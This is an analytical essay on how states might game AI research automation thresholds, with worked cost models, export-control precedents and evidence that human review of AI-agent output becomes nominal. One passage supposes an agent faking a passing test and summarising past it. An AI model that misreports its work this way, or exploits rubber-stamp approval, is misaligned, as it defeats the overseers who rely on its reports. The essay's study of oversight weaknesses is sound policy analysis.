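# Nominal human sign-off and other ways to game AI research automation thresholds

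## What an AI research automation threshold is, and why a state would game it

An AI research automation threshold is a stated level of AI involvement in AI research that should trigger a response from other states when a project crosses it. The idea comes from strategists who think that a country whose AI systems could do AI research without people might gain a lead that no rival could close. They want governments to make clear in advance that they would disrupt any project that reached that stage. A state that wants the research without the disruption can look for a way to organize the work that technically stays under the threshold as worded.

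### What AI research consists of

Research at a large AI company runs in a cycle. Researchers choose a question, write the code and gather the data for an experiment, run it on accelerators (specialised chips, such as GPUs, that train and run AI models), read the results and decide what to try next. Ideas that work go into the next large model. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides this work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. The "Run" category alone covers watching and repairing training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. Other tasks depend on what researchers call taste, such as judging whether a promising training recipe deserves a much larger trial.

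A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, records that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming.

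Full automation would take people out of the cycle. The amount of research would then depend on how many agents a developer's chips could run, and no longer on how many researchers it could hire. Each generation of agents would help build a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, which the company calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable. The fear is that such a loop would run faster than people could supervise it or rival governments could respond. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has talked of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month".

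One danger is that the leading state keeps control of the resulting AI and uses it against everyone else. Another is that it loses control of the AI, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies.

### The proposal that states deter each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no major power would let a rival approach superintelligence unopposed, because either the rival's success or its loss of control would endanger that power's survival. Each power would therefore threaten to sabotage the other's project, by means ranging from covert interference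 with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders, data centres built far from cities, and some transparency into what those data centres do.

This only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but here a rival would sabotage the project before it finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat therefore works even if the victim cannot tell who carried out the sabotage. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and because security at most laboratories is lax.

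Deterrence also needs a definition of what would trigger the sabotage. Hendrycks gave the example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" in a post on X, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.) He and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion and distinguish it from present-day research in which AI assists people.

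Critics have challenged this line for several reasons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could pull decisively ahead, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a gap of months into a much larger one. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has observed a recursion, but full automation is a poor threshold if Abecassis is even roughly right. MIRI similarly argues that a government that waits for fully automated research to begin has almost no margin for error. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration could start well before the last task is automated.

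Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without ever saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. Some vagueness makes it harder for an evader to stay just below the line, but it also makes it harder for anyone to show that the evader has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a term as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would deter nobody.

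### Approval and assistance

An older wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. In a 2024 consensus statement, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, participants wrote that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance".

A person can approve any amount of research in a second, but assisting means doing some of the work, which takes hours and usually leaves evidence that an inspector could examine. If agents in a laboratory choose, run and write up every experiment, and a director signs a list of them each Friday, the research has human approval but no human assistance. The reverse happens when technicians keep the machines running and engineers tidy up the agents' code, while the agents decide for themselves which changes go into the next model. The statement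 forbids both arrangements because it joins "approval" and "assistance" with "and". If a diplomat shortened the phrase to "human approval", the director's weekly signature would be enough to comply.

Even the full sentence leaves room for gaming. It doesn't specify how much assistance counts, so one engineer who replaces a faulty cable has arguably assisted. It also doesn't specify what an approver must know, though Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless.

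The Dialogues' wording would catch a project earlier than Hendrycks's would. His threshold is *fully* automated research, so a state can point to any task that people still do and claim to be below it. A project crosses the Dialogues' threshold if either human approval or human assistance is missing. That threshold also applies to what a system can do, so a laboratory that built a system capable of improving itself unaided would breach it even if staff signed off on every change.

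### Epoch AI's scale and Anthropic's 26%

Neither wording gives degrees of automation. Epoch AI's task list does, because it rates every task from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything |
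| 3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

In September 2026 Anthropic applied this scale to its own AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies allocate computing power. According to Mint, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at "collaborates" or higher, and none of the work Anthropic measured has reached level 5.

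The word "leads" can be misleading because a person is still involved. At level 3 a person still makes the decisions along the way, while at level 4 the person states the goal, steers occasionally, and approves the result. The 26% therefore has a human supervisor and approver by definition, and it would pass a threshold that required only human approval. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition does not require the approver to understand the work.

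The upper boundary matters more for an automation threshold, and the definitions differ there. Epoch AI's level 5 allows for "little or no human involvement". In Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, the AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and builds, tests and deploys a solution without a human in the loop. If agents complete a task from start to finish and an employee then clicks "approve" without reading, an assessor could reasonably put the task at level 5 under Epoch AI's definition, since a click is very little involvement. Under Anthropic's definition, the click would keep the task out of level 5. A state that wanted to report a low level of automation would therefore choose Anthropic's definition.

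The scale also rates tasks one at a time, while the worry is about the research process as a whole. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows which tasks would have to be automated before progress took off, and that some human tasks may simply stop being done. Agents that pass results directly to one another may not need a memo summarising the key findings. A state could keep people writing such memos and truthfully report that its research was not fully automated.

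All of Anthropic's figures are self-reported. The company built its index from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to monitor such metrics.

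METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates how much AI is speeding up the research, whereas Anthropic's index measures who does the work. METR put the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia, and attributed about four-fifths of the speed-up to AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It found that the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic had invited METR to do the assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

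### Crossing the line, avoiding it and concealing the work

A state that wants fully automated research has three options. It can cross the threshold openly and accept the risk of sabotage. It can practise avoidance, arranging the work to fall outside the threshold's wording without changing its substance. Or it can practise concealment, hiding work that the wording covers or falsifying records so that a rival doesn't learn of it. Tax law similarly distinguishes avoidance, which is legal, from evasion, which is a crime.

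Avoidance works when a state can get what the threshold was supposed to prevent without crossing it. Concealment works when rivals cannot monitor the threshold. A rival needs better intelligence or inspection to find a hidden data centre, and redrafting the threshold will not help. But if a director really does sign a list every Friday, the rival needs a better definition, because more inspectors would only confirm that the signatures are genuine. The same signature can be part of avoidance or concealment. If the rule asks for approval and the director signs without reading, the state is avoiding the threshold. If the record also claims a two-hour review that never took place, the state is concealing what happened by falsifying the record.

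A state that avoids crossing the threshold can speed up its research without triggering a response. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Genuine approval therefore slows research, and slows it more as the agents improve. Signing without reviewing takes almost no time. If a threshold counts both as "approval", states have an incentive to skip the review and just sign.

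Gaming a threshold can delay a rival's response, even though no court enforces thresholds between great powers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to disrupt whatever they perceive as an imminent threat, whether or not it meets a formal definition, so literal compliance would not protect a state whose rival had already decided to act. But governments seldom reach that decision easily, because an attack on another country's data centres needs leaders willing to order it and allies who will at least tolerate it. MIRI warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. Gaming the threshold also gives the state a legal argument for each step. The argument need not fully convince the rival, because if a recursion takes months, even a dispute over definitions that lasts several weeks is a valuable delay.

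Evasion by a state also differs from evasion by a company. A company that games a rule faces a regulator who can demand its files, courts that can fine it, and competitors who may report it. A state answers to no regulator and writes the laws under which its laboratories operate. It can set up new legal entities, order private firms to cooperate, classify the records and decide which foreigners may enter the country. Its motives are also stronger, because a company stands to lose revenue, while a government that believes the strategists' account thinks it may lose its independence. But a state attracts the full attention of foreign intelligence services and risks sabotage as a penalty. Some governments may also know little about what their own companies are doing, so a project could pass a threshold without any official deciding that it should.

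### Where US–China talks stand

Accounts of the 2026 meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping give no sign that they agreed on an automation threshold. The two met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September meeting produced a channel for communicating about AI safety. The White House also said the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

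The Shenzhen meeting brought a more specific commitment, about weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who said afterwards that the two leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Since this commitment concerns the use of AI in war, a laboratory would still be free to automate all of its research. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks together and to keep AI under human control at all times. "Human control" has the same weakness as "human approval", since each government can decide for itself how much control is enough.

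The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the less established outlet BigGo Finance, reported that the leaders had agreed to minimum guardrails for AI safety and that Trump had spoken of discussing superintelligence without defining it. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the word for systems that do not yet exist, while the White House uses it for AI in general, so a treaty that used it without a definition could cover all AI or no existing system. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

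## How to test a threshold for weak points

A state that wants to get around a threshold will look for the easiest way to do it, and whoever writes the threshold can look first. They can write down what the threshold is a proxy for, examine each part of its wording, and list the ways a state could satisfy that wording without giving up any research, estimating how hard each would be.

An automation threshold is meant to detect AI research that runs at machine speed without depending on people. One test of dependence is whether the work would slow much if all the researchers stayed home for a month. Hardly anyone will run that experiment, but asking the question is a way to tell gaming from compliance. If a state responds to a threshold by hiring 500 people to sit in an office, it lowers the measured automation without reducing the danger, as it would by hiring 500 researchers who really direct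 the agents.

### The five parts of the wording

Any threshold has to settle five things, whether or not its authors noticed:

- **The human role:** what people must do, or stop doing, for the line to count as crossed.
- **The organisation:** whose work the assessor adds together.
- **The activity:** what counts as AI research, and in what unit.
- **The place:** where the work has to happen.
- **The period:** whether the reading is for a moment, a month or a year.

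Hendrycks's example, "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", covers the human role ("fully automated") and the activity ("AI research"). It leaves out the other three, including place and time period. Because it names no place, a rival would read it as covering AIs anywhere in the world, while a state with agents in a third country would say they belonged to someone else. Because it gives no time period, a state could run the agents in bursts and argue about whether "thousands" meant the peak or the average.

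For each part of the threshold, the tester asks what change would lower the reading without changing the research. A state could exploit the human role through nominal approval, the organisation by splitting the work among legal entities, the activity by labelling research agents as products, the place by moving agents abroad, and the period through simple timing tricks. The tester then estimates how much progress and money the state would lose by making each change, and how likely a rival would be to notice.

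### The cheapest workaround

A state needs only one workaround, so a metric is only as strong as its cheapest one:

**strength of a metric = the minimum, over all possible moves, of (lost progress + money + chance of detection × penalty)**

Everything in the brackets has to be in the same unit, such as dollars. The penalty is what the state would lose if its rival responded, for example by sabotaging a data centre. Avoidance doesn't violate the threshold's wording, so a rival that notices it must still decide whether to treat it as a breach. For avoidance, "chance of detection" therefore means the chance that the rival both notices and acts.

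The state will compare this minimum with the cost of complying honestly, so the threshold works only if the minimum is higher. Because the formula takes a minimum, inspecting one part more closely doesn't make the threshold harder to game while another part is easier to game.

### A quick test on an invented project

The reference project and its figures are invented, although the number of agents is close to Anthropic's. The project employs 1,000 researchers, who cost $1 billion a year in total, and runs 30,000 research agents. It has 100,000 accelerators, which cost $20,000 each a year and draw 150 megawatts in total. The research agents run on 30,000 of them, training and experiments use 40,000, and the other 30,000 serve customers. Research therefore costs $2.4 billion a year, with $1 billion going to researchers and $1.4 billion to the 70,000 accelerators that don't serve customers.

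The metric to test is the capital share, which is spending on compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as one of fourteen metrics for tracking automation. The paper suggests that a rising share could be a sign of automation, because money moves from salaries to compute as agents replace researchers. The reference project's capital share is 1.4 / 2.4, or 58%.

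Suppose a government announces that a state crosses the threshold if any company on its territory spends more than 70% of its AI research budget on compute in a calendar year. Then one company's AI agents become able to run the whole research cycle, so it no longer needs 600 of its researchers. If it dismisses them, salaries fall to $0.4 billion while compute stays at $1.4 billion, and compute's share of the budget rises to 78%, above the threshold. The state can bring the share back under 70% in several ways.

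The threshold measures human work by pay, so the company could keep 200 of the 600 people on the payroll with nothing to do. That would cost $200 million a year and bring the share down to exactly 70%. Those 200 people would also know about the arrangement and might disclose it.

The state could do better by lowering the price the company pays for chips. If a state-owned firm buys the accelerators and rents them to the company for $13,333 a year each instead of $20,000, the company's compute bill falls to $0.93 billion and its capital share returns to 70%. The state covers the difference, but the chips cost the country the same either way. A rival that counted buildings or megawatts would see no change.

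Measuring over a calendar year can also lower the figure. If the 600 leave on 1 July, salaries for the year come to $0.7 billion and the figure is 67%, although the project was at 78% for the last six months of it. Splitting the company in two or renting some of the chips abroad would also lower the figure.

The numbers in this comparison of the options are guesses. Suppose sabotage would delay the project by a year. The project's full budget is $3 billion a year, so a lost year is worth $3 billion and a lost month $250 million. Suppose also that a rival would notice and act on the cheap rent 10% of the time and on the idle payroll 20% of the time. To comply honestly, the project would keep the same 200 researchers and let them actually direct the agents, which might slow the work by two months a year.

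| What the state does | Lost progress | Money | Chance of detection × penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents the chips out cheaply | $0 | $0 | 10% × $3 billion | $300 million |
| Keeps 200 idle researchers | $0 | $200 million | 20% × $3 billion | $800 million |
| Complies, with 200 working researchers | $500 million | $200 million | $0 | $700 million |

On these figures, the cheapest way to game the metric is for the state to rent out the chips at a low price, so gaming it costs at most $300 million. Valuing every accelerator at its market price, whoever owns it, fixes this. The cheapest trick in the table is then the idle payroll, at $800 million, which is slightly more than honest compliance costs. The test has to be repeated after each fix, because closing one gap raises the cost of gaming the metric only to that of the next cheapest move. Here splitting the company would probably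 come next.

Honest compliance is better for the state than the idle payroll, however much the state values a month of progress, because both cost $200 million and honest compliance loses fewer months. It loses two, while the idle payroll has a 20% chance of losing twelve, an expected loss of 2.4. But a small drop in the chance of detection reverses the result. If the rival would catch the idle payroll less than one time in six, the state does better to cheat.

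### The A800 and H800

American export controls on AI chips show the same pattern with real products. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required exporters from October 2022 to get a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions. The first was a performance of 4,800 or more, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that did 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second would just meet this condition. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This interconnect speed matters because developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips, which wait for one another if the links are slow.

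The rule covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had good reason to build a chip that the rule didn't cover. Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier American restriction had put $400 million of the company's quarterly sales to China at risk. Nvidia's A100 chip transferred data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. For China it offered the A800, which according to The Express Tribune transferred data at 400. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that buyers could reprogram to go faster.

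The H800 followed in 2023 as the Chinese version of the newer H100. Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China* cites an industry source who put the H800's transfer rate at about half that of the H100. Nvidia declined to give the difference. Slower links put Chinese buyers at a disadvantage, especially in large installations, but Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out that the 2022 limits did not reduce the performance of individual processors.

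Nvidia offered the chips openly and said they complied with the rules, so it risked no penalty for being noticed and the last term in the formula was close to zero. The only deterrents were the cost of the redesign and the loss of some speed. When a commenter argued that companies' own compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

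The agency also concluded that some chips outside the rule were nearly as capable for training AI models, though it did not name Nvidia's chips in that passage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the test, effective 17 November 2023. A data-centre chip fell in the most restricted class if its total processing performance, a more carefully defined version of the old measure, was at least 4,800, whatever its interconnect speed, or if it was at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density was at least 5.92. Density is roughly performance for the chip's area, and the agency added it to stop buyers from simply combining a larger number of smaller chips. Exporters of some chips just below these limits had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

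The published rule is confusing about the transfer-rate parameter. In a reply to a commenter, the agency wrote that it was keeping the parameter, but the new definition doesn't include one. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Tom's Hardware expected the change to end sales of both chips to China.

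To get below the 2023 limits, a designer has to cut the chip's computing power or spread it over a larger area. The easiest way to comply therefore removes much of the capability the agency wanted to keep from China, whereas slowing the links had removed only a little.

The two rules also combine their conditions differently, and a drafter who uses several metrics faces the same choice. Under the 2022 rule, a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, so a designer could avoid the rule by failing whichever was easier. Under the 2023 rule, either limit is enough, so a designer has to stay below both. If a threshold requires both a high capital share and a large number of agents, a state needs to lower only one of them to stay under it. If either is enough, the state has to lower both. Chan and colleagues also recommend using metrics together, because none of them tracks automation perfectly.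 Making either metric sufficient causes more false alarms, because a project that has automated nothing may cross one of the lines by accident.

The United States took thirteen months to repair its trade rule. That was tolerable for a rule the agency could rewrite on its own authority. An automation threshold may not allow as much time, because recursive self-improvement could be over in months. The rival state could also object, with some justification, to changing the threshold.

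### Goodhart's law

The A800 is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people have a reason to control it. Before October 2022, interconnect speed was a fair sign of a powerful AI chip because buyers wanted both high performance and fast links, and the best chips had both. Once 600 gigabytes a second became a legal limit, Nvidia had a reason to make powerful chips with slower links.

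Capital share could change in the same way. Companies today hire people and buy chips to get research done, so the balance between the two is evidence of how they do it. If a 70% capital share could lead to an attack on a data centre, the finance ministry would start to care about the share itself. Evidence from before a threshold exists will therefore tend to overstate how well a metric works afterwards. A drafter can pay a few lawyers, accountants and engineers to get the reference project under the threshold as worded, instead of relying on past correlations.

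## How human approval becomes nominal

The human role is usually the easiest part of a threshold to game, because a signature takes a second to add and leaves a genuine record. Approval is nominal when a person signs off but the signature has no effect on what the AI systems do. A government that wants nominal approval could order its laboratories to work this way, but it may not have to, because approval tends to lose its effect as agents produce more, even in a laboratory whose managers take it seriously.

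Chan and colleagues describe oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. An approver therefore needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad result and the power to stop it.

### From reading to signing

Human approval can become nominal when AI agents produce more results than people have time to review properly. Suppose that each of the reference project's 30,000 research agents finishes two results a day, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training code, and people must approve all 60,000. If each of the 1,000 researchers spends an hour a day on this, each result gets one minute, which is long enough to read a title and a headline number. Reviewing each result for thirty minutes would take 30,000 hours a day, or 3,750 full-time reviewers. At the researchers' average cost of $1 million a year, they would cost $3.75 billion a year.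 The project now spends $3 billion a year in total, with $1 billion going to researchers and $2 billion to its 100,000 accelerators, including the 30,000 that serve customers.

The project could instead keep the thirty-minute reviews and cut output. If each researcher spent an hour a day on review, together they would cover 2,000 results a day, which is the work of 1,000 agents. The other 29,000 agents would sit idle, which a state that thinks it is in a race is unlikely to accept.

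Approving results in batches takes much less time than approving them one by one. Suppose the project has a hundred teams, each team submits its 600 results for the day as one package, and a director spends six minutes on each package. The directors then need a total of ten hours to approve everything the project produced that day.

| Arrangement | Results covered per day | Time per result | Human hours per day |
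|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers spend half an hour on everything | 60,000 | 30 minutes | 30,000 |
| Each researcher reviews for an hour, properly | 2,000 | 30 minutes | 1,000 |
| Each researcher reviews for an hour, covering everything | 60,000 | 1 minute | 1,000 |
| Directors approve batches of 600 | 60,000 | 0.6 seconds | 10 |

Three of the four arrangements produce a record that a person approved every result. Batching also makes it harder to refuse, because a director who doubts one result has to either let it through or hold up the other 599.

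Nobody can read 600 results in six minutes, so the director reads a summary written by the agents. If an agent has misread its own experiment, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. If it has faked a passing test, the summary is unlikely to mention it. Two OpenAI researchers already describe relying on AI in this way, though their remarks don't show how common it is. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote the pseudonymous researcher roon, who said staff have no choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced.

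Acceptance can then become the default. At first a result waits until someone approves it, and later it goes ahead unless someone objects within, say, a day. A laboratory could call both approval, but under the second rule a result that everyone is too busy to read still goes into the next model. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a guide to the stages of AI adoption in July 2026. Bodkin and colleagues quote its fourth step, at which hundreds to thousands of agents run while people "monitor by exception". Cherny wrote that Anthropic was on the third step and pushing toward the fourth.

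Finally, the approver may lack the knowledge or authority to refuse. Relying on agents can make the lack of knowledge worse. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. As for authority, a junior employee can hardly stop a national project on a hunch, and a ministry that wants the results can overrule or replace anyone who tries. Such a person may still be blamed when something goes wrong. Bodkin and colleagues mention Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which a human is accountable for a system that they cannot understand or control.

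### What happens to review when output grows

The best evidence on how human approval becomes nominal comes from ordinary software companies and open-source projects. There, a colleague normally reviews each proposed change to a program, called a pull request, before it is merged into the main version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and by April 2026 the company had roughly done so. Total pull request volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

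The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around 50%. So among the changes a human reviewed, the share approved without a comment rose from a little over half to about seven in ten. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Automated review rose from 19% of pull requests to 84%, and the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

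A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a reviewer may read it closely and find nothing wrong. The study covers a single company that makes customer-support software, and He and colleagues describe the review trends without claiming to isolate their cause. Still, review thinned out there without anyone trying to fool a foreign government. It thinned out because output grew faster than the supply of reviewers, and the company's chosen measure, merged pull requests, didn't capture the decline in review.

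Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests (proposed code changes) from 2,135 public AI projects on GitHub, belonging to 224 organisations, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Among changes without detectable AI involvement, the share with at least one human review stayed near 80% in both periods. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when they weighted the projects by number of contributors.

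Comments fell much further. At the start of 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate was 46% of that for changes without detected AI use and 36% for those with it. Part of the fall is due to changes getting longer. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from around 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use also drew about 1.1 comments each in June 2026. How alarming this is depends on whether longer changes need more comments. They may not if AI code is merely wordier, but if every added line can hide a mistake, the larger fall in comments per line is more relevant.

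The study's high-volume accounts are the closest comparison to the reference project. The study identified 42 accounts that had merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter, and called their owners fleet operators. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. Only 3–7% of their changes received any line-by-line comments, compared with 20–26% for everyone else. Three hundred pull requests a quarter is about five per working day, while each researcher in the reference project is responsible for 60 results a day.

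Much of the fall in reviews for these accounts may come from new projects entering the sample. Among the 332 repositories that were active throughout, the review rate was typically about 40% in the later period. Bodkin and colleagues also defined these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote their code. Their method detects only AI use that leaves a visible trace, so some of the "non-AI" changes surely had AI help. Practices inside a frontier laboratory may also be quite different from those in public repositories.

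Other evidence suggests that reviewers don't approve a change simply because a machine wrote it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it studied drew more comments on average than those written by people. He and colleagues found that AI-labelled changes at their company drew about 9% more comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. Agents' changes merged faster than human ones in the first study, perhaps because they were narrower in scope, but took about 20% longer from first review to merging at He and colleagues' company. This evidence suggests that the main problem is the total amount of work, because reviewers can give each AI change as much attention as a human one and still leave a growing share of all changes unread.

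### Approval as a habit

Even reviewers who have time to check a machine's proposals can start accepting them unchecked, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Coding agents that ask permission before running a command offer a direct test of human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. In the reference project, a researcher who spends a minute on each result would review 50 of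 them within an hour.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and approving a command is a smaller judgement than approving an experiment. The company also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, and plans presumably come up far less often than commands. People seem to exercise judgement when the decisions are few and each one matters.

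Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A state that wanted human sign-off to be nominal could therefore promise the signers that nobody would hold them responsible.

Professional qualifications don't keep approval from becoming nominal. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were signing off on claim rejections within seconds. A rule that required only a doctor's decision would have counted each of those signatures.

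### Escaping the top of the scale

On Anthropic's version of the automation scale, level 5 requires that no human is in the loop, so one click of approval keeps a task out of it. The same is true of a whole project. If the reference project's agents do everything and nobody signs off, all 60,000 results a day are at level 5. If the directors start approving results in batches, their ten hours of work a day move all 60,000 to level 4, even though the agents run the same experiments and the same changes go into the next model.

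A strict assessor could object that the work isn't level 4, because the definition Anthropic used has a human who "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", and the directors only approve outputs. The work would then fit neither level, and the state would naturally argue for the lower one.

It may be possible to evade any precise line in this way. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which one participant said that a more concrete red line becomes more "decoupled" from the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent. A signature requirement is very concrete, but the presence of a signature is almost no evidence of who is doing the research.

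A better test of human approval is what would change if the signature were left out. If the directors approved every package for three months, leaving it out might have changed nothing. But a reviewer with excellent agents would also refuse very little, so a low refusal rate alone doesn't show that approval is nominal.

### When light review is reasonable

Many engineers would defend light review, and they have a fair case, since people have never read everything. At He's company, most pull requests received no written comments even before the AI target, and in the open-source projects of early 2024, more than a fifth of merged changes had no formal human review.

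Thinner review at the company He and colleagues studied did not lead to an obvious drop in quality either. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. After merging an AI-labelled change, developers were busier in general, but they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the company may have applied the AI label to safer changes, so they claim only that quality did not decline suddenly.

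Automated checks can also catch more than tired people do. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that a human had approved, while humans stopped 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Chan and colleagues add that agents leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that automating routine work could free researchers to do more reviewing. If all 1,000 researchers in the reference project did nothing but review for eight hours a day, they would have eight minutes per result.

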